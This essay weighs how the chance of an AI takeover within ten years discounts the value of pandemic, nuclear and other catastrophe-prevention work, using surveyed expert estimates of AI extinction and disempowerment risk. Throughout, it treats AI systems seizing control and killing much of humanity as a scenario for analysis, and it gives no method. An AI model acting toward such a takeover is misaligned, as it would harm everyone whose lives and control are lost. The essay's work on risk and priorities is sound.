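The median answer to the same question was 5% in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered an adapted version. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' 16.2% in 2023. The paper attributes the gap to factors including an audience that chose to attend, small changes in the question and more than two years of AI progress.

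People who work on these dangers gave higher estimates than most AI researchers. In *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in February 2026 estimated "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking on the subject.

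The summit question doesn't mention AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from the effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Using that answer as p would count the risk of nuclear war as a reason to put less value on preventing it.

In the discussion of the survey, Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, gave a much more usable figure of about 35% for the chance of an AI takeover within ten years. He also mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's view that a takeover would kill about half of humanity. If the takeover is equally likely in each of the ten years, it comes after five years on average. Half the people saved from the standing catastrophe would survive the takeover and live another 35 years, so r is (5 + 0.5 × 35)/40, or 0.56. On these figures, prevention keeps about 0.85 of its value.

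Several researchers at AI companies published alarming estimates in the autumn of 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three of them:

- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%.
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, with no date.
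- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

Irving gave his estimate in interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade calls its sample unrepresentative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part. Paul Christiano also warned of danger "in the very near term", but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him only on a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control, with no number.

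Experts outside the companies disagree just as widely. *Svenska Dagbladet*, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the risk low, and a third group thought too little was known to give a number, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates from below 0.01% (the AI pioneer Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

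The next table treats some of these answers as if each were the probability of a takeover in ten years.

| Who | What they estimated | Answer | Share kept, r = 0.25 | Share kept, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, median | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no date | 10% | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| AI safety leaders, median | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
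| Shlegeris | AI takeover within ten years | 35% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Irving | Extinction, no date | 50% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Williams | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a slowdown | 70% | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Only Shlegeris's answer fits this reading well. Estimates that run to 2100 or have no date include takeovers that would come too late to take many years of life from most people alive now, so they make prevention look worse than it is. Williams's date makes it look better than it is. With only three years left, r is 3/40, and prevention keeps 0.35 of its value. That is the lowest figure any of these estimates supports, apart from near-certain ones like Yampolskiy's, and Williams's estimate applies only if governments and companies do nothing.

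Extinction estimates leave out takeovers that people survive. If Greenblatt is right that extinction follows about a quarter of takeovers, and extinction by AI requires a takeover, Hubinger's 10% implies a 40% chance of takeover. With half of humanity surviving on average, prevention would keep 1 − 0.4 × 0.375, or 0.85, of its value. By the same ratio, Irving's 50% would imply a 200% chance of takeover, so Irving must think takeovers are much deadlier than Greenblatt does.

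Estimates of "AI catastrophe" are the hardest to use because they include disasters that people cause with AI. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1% if it is slow. Some of that risk could come from engineered pandemics, which pandemic prevention is meant to stop. In Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a report on a poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, more than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, but 38% named malicious use by people as the main danger of the next ten years. An expert who fears AI-designed pathogens more than takeover has a reason to value pandemic defences more, even if their estimate of AI catastrophe seems to be a reason to value them less.

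Some thresholds for catastrophe are also far lower. An MIT panel of 272 experts, described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. It judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each more than 10% likely to reach that level by 2030. A $100 billion loss would be almost no evidence about p.

### Worthless, worth less, or outweighed

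In the 2025 Rethink Priorities essay, Hayley Clatterbuck and Arvo Muñoz Morán answered the claim that misaligned AI makes other causes useless. They pointed out that other work keeps most of its value unless an AI catastrophe is very likely. If people avoid one in 90% of futures, work on global health and animal welfare still matters in that 90%. This case is the top left entry in the first table, where r is zero and p is 10%.

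They added that people survive in some doom scenarios. Some work outside AI could make a bad future less terrible, for example by making a permanent dictatorship less likely, and such work becomes more valuable. They also objected that the uncertainty people cite against other causes applies to AI safety work too. If nobody can predict how the arrival of advanced AI will go, nobody can be confident that today's AI safety projects will improve it, and some may have brought dangerous AI closer.

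The answer is correct but limited. Commenters made two good objections, one of which was that even the moderate version of the argument, a cut of 50 to 90%, would justify moving a lot of money.

Under the formula, if r is zero, prevention loses half its value only when p reaches 50%. In the standing example, p has to reach 67%, and the loss can't exceed 75%, whatever p is. The median AI researcher's estimate of 10% for p gives a loss of 7.5 to 10%, well below the commenter's range. For most of the people quoted above, the loss would fall in that range only under pessimistic assumptions about survival.

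Whether a cut in a project's value changes a donor's decision depends on how much better the project was than the donor's best alternative. If a nuclear project loses 60% of its value and the alternative loses nothing, the project is still better if it was three times as good to begin with, but not if it was twice as good.

Clatterbuck's reply that AI can also make some present work more valuable matters a lot for pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity experts thought that AI matching top virologists would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely. If the danger of a much deadlier pandemic rose by the same factor, a project that removed a tenth of that danger would be worth five times as much. A 50% chance of takeover, with r at 0.25, would cut that to about three times as much. The comparison is rough, since the experts were considering epidemics that kill 100,000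 people, but the increase easily outweighs the discount. Nuclear risk would have to rise by 60% to cancel the same discount.

The other objection was that AI work could be much more important than other work without making the other work any less valuable. The commenter who raised this thought it was the main reason people favour AI, and that the essay had left it out. Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán had chosen a narrower question. Their side replied that they doubted AI work was almost always better, and said a donor should also consider how others spend their money and what each person is good at.

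Comparing life-years shows how different the two claims are. Removing one percentage point from the chance of the standing catastrophe saves 0.01 × 40 billion = 400 million life-years if no takeover comes. Removing one point from the chance of a takeover that kills 8 billion people in ten years saves 0.01 × 8 billion × 30 = 2.4 billion. That is six times as much, even without the argument that prevention saves only the years before takeover. If p is 50%, the figure for the standing catastrophe falls to 250 million and the ratio rises to almost ten. Most of the advantage of AI work therefore comes from the larger number of people at risk, and discounting for a possible takeover multiplies it only by a further 1.6.

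Someone who favours AI work for this reason should therefore say so, since the discount adds little. The ratio also leaves out cost. If a point of nuclear risk cost a tenth as much to remove as a point of takeover risk, the money would do slightly more good spent on nuclear risk, even with a 50% chance of takeover. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either cost. One commenter thought that funding for existential risks other than AI had already fallen dramatically. If so, some cheap projects in those areas may be unfunded.

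### Planning as if takeover will be avoided

Some people respond to uncertainty about takeover by planning only for futures without it. More is at stake in those futures. Prevention saves four times as many life-years there in the running example, and the gap in long-term value is usually far larger. A person who gives up because takeover seems likely does nothing for the futures that could still go well.

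The chance of takeover, p, cancels out when we compare projects that would lose all their value in a takeover, because each is worth (1 − p) times its value without a takeover. If, without a takeover, one programme to help civilisation recover from nuclear war would be three times as good as another, it is three times as good at any p below 100%.

Planning as if AI takeover won't happen leads to mistakes when comparing other work with AI safety. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates work that lowers takeover risk from work that improves the future if people avoid takeover. The value of the second kind is the size of the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding takeover. If preventing war is worth nothing when takeover follows, someone who leaves out that chance overrates work to prevent war by a factor of two when the chance of takeover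 is 50%, and by a factor of ten when it is 90%.

It can also hide the value that remains in takeover worlds. In the standing example, these worlds contribute a fifth of the expected life-years if p is 50%, half if it is 80%, and about 70% if it is 90%. A person who is very pessimistic about AI and cares about people alive now should therefore plan mainly for the years before takeover. ScienceMon similarly argues that donors who are at least 99% sure of extinction can either fund alignment research or a ban on AI development, or accept death and give to charities that help people soon, which then look quite good. For long-term value, however, r is often close to zero, so nearly all the expected value lies in futures without a takeover, even if they are unlikely.

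Another risk is adding more hopeful assumptions to the first. Suppose a donor assumes that people avoid takeover (50% likely), that AI progress is slow (30%) and that rival governments cooperate (20%). If these are independent, there is only a 3% chance that all three hold. A plan that depends on them might still be the best, but only if it would achieve at least 33 times as much when they hold as a plan that works either way.

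Optimism about AI also changes V. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a fatal takeover in ten years and a 50% chance that AI goes well and gives everyone 300 good years after that. Each person saved from the catastrophe then gains 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 310 = 160 years on average, four times the 40 they would gain if transformative AI never came. So a person who expects AI to be extremely powerful, and is unsure how it will turn out, can have more reason to prevent a pandemic than someone who thinks AI is hype. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, the 160 years are worth about 0.9 times as much as the ordinary 40, and the two people's reasons are about equally strong.

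### Time to benefit

Delay reduces a project's value less when a takeover is only possible than when it is certain. A stockpile of protective masks, for example, would be ready in two years, while better air filtration in most large buildings might take fifteen. Suppose the masks would stop a pandemic in year 2, the filters would stop one in year 15, and the two projects would be equally valuable if no takeover came.

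People saved in year 2 would have about 38 years left without a takeover, and eight if a takeover killed everyone in year 10. The masks would therefore keep 8/38, or 0.21, of their value if that takeover happened, while the filters would keep none, because they would not be ready until five years after everyone had died.

| Probability of takeover in ten years | Masks, ready in 2 years | Filters, ready in 15 years | How much better the filters must be to match |
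|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.90 | 1.02 times |
| 50% | 0.61 | 0.50 | 1.2 times |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.10 | 2.9 times |

At a 10% chance of takeover, the delay hardly matters, and a donor should choose the better project. Even at 50%, the slow project is better if it would ordinarily do a quarter more good. Only someone close to certain of a takeover within ten years should choose a faster project that would ordinarily do much less good.

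Speed matters more if people survive the takeover. If half of humanity survives and lives ordinary lives, the masks keep (8 + 0.5 × 30)/38, or 0.61, of their value in a takeover world. The filters still have no value in that world if the AIs would prevent pandemics after the takeover anyway. At even odds of takeover, the filters must then be 1.6 times as valuable as the masks in a world without takeover to match them overall.

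Uncertainty about the date of takeover raises the value of slow projects. If a fatal takeover would come in either 10 or 25 years, with equal probability, people saved by the filters in year 15 might still get ten of their remaining 25 years. If takeover itself has a 50% chance, the filters keep 0.6 of their value and the masks 0.7. A fifteen-year project begun now would be ready in late 2041. In the February survey, the safety leaders' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, but the latest was 2045, so takeover might come after such a project is finished.

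Forethought's note gives a further reason not to drop slow projects. It argues that takeover is probably less likely if advanced AI arrives later, since governments and researchers would have more time to prepare. But there would also be more years in which a war or pandemic could strike. Assuming no takeover and no extreme concentration of power, the note's two writers guess the chance of such a catastrophe over the next century at 1.5% and 3% if AI research is fully automated by 2027, and at 4.5% and 5% if that happens by 2045. If the pattern is right, slow projects would finish in the futures where people most need the protection and are most likely to avoid a takeover.
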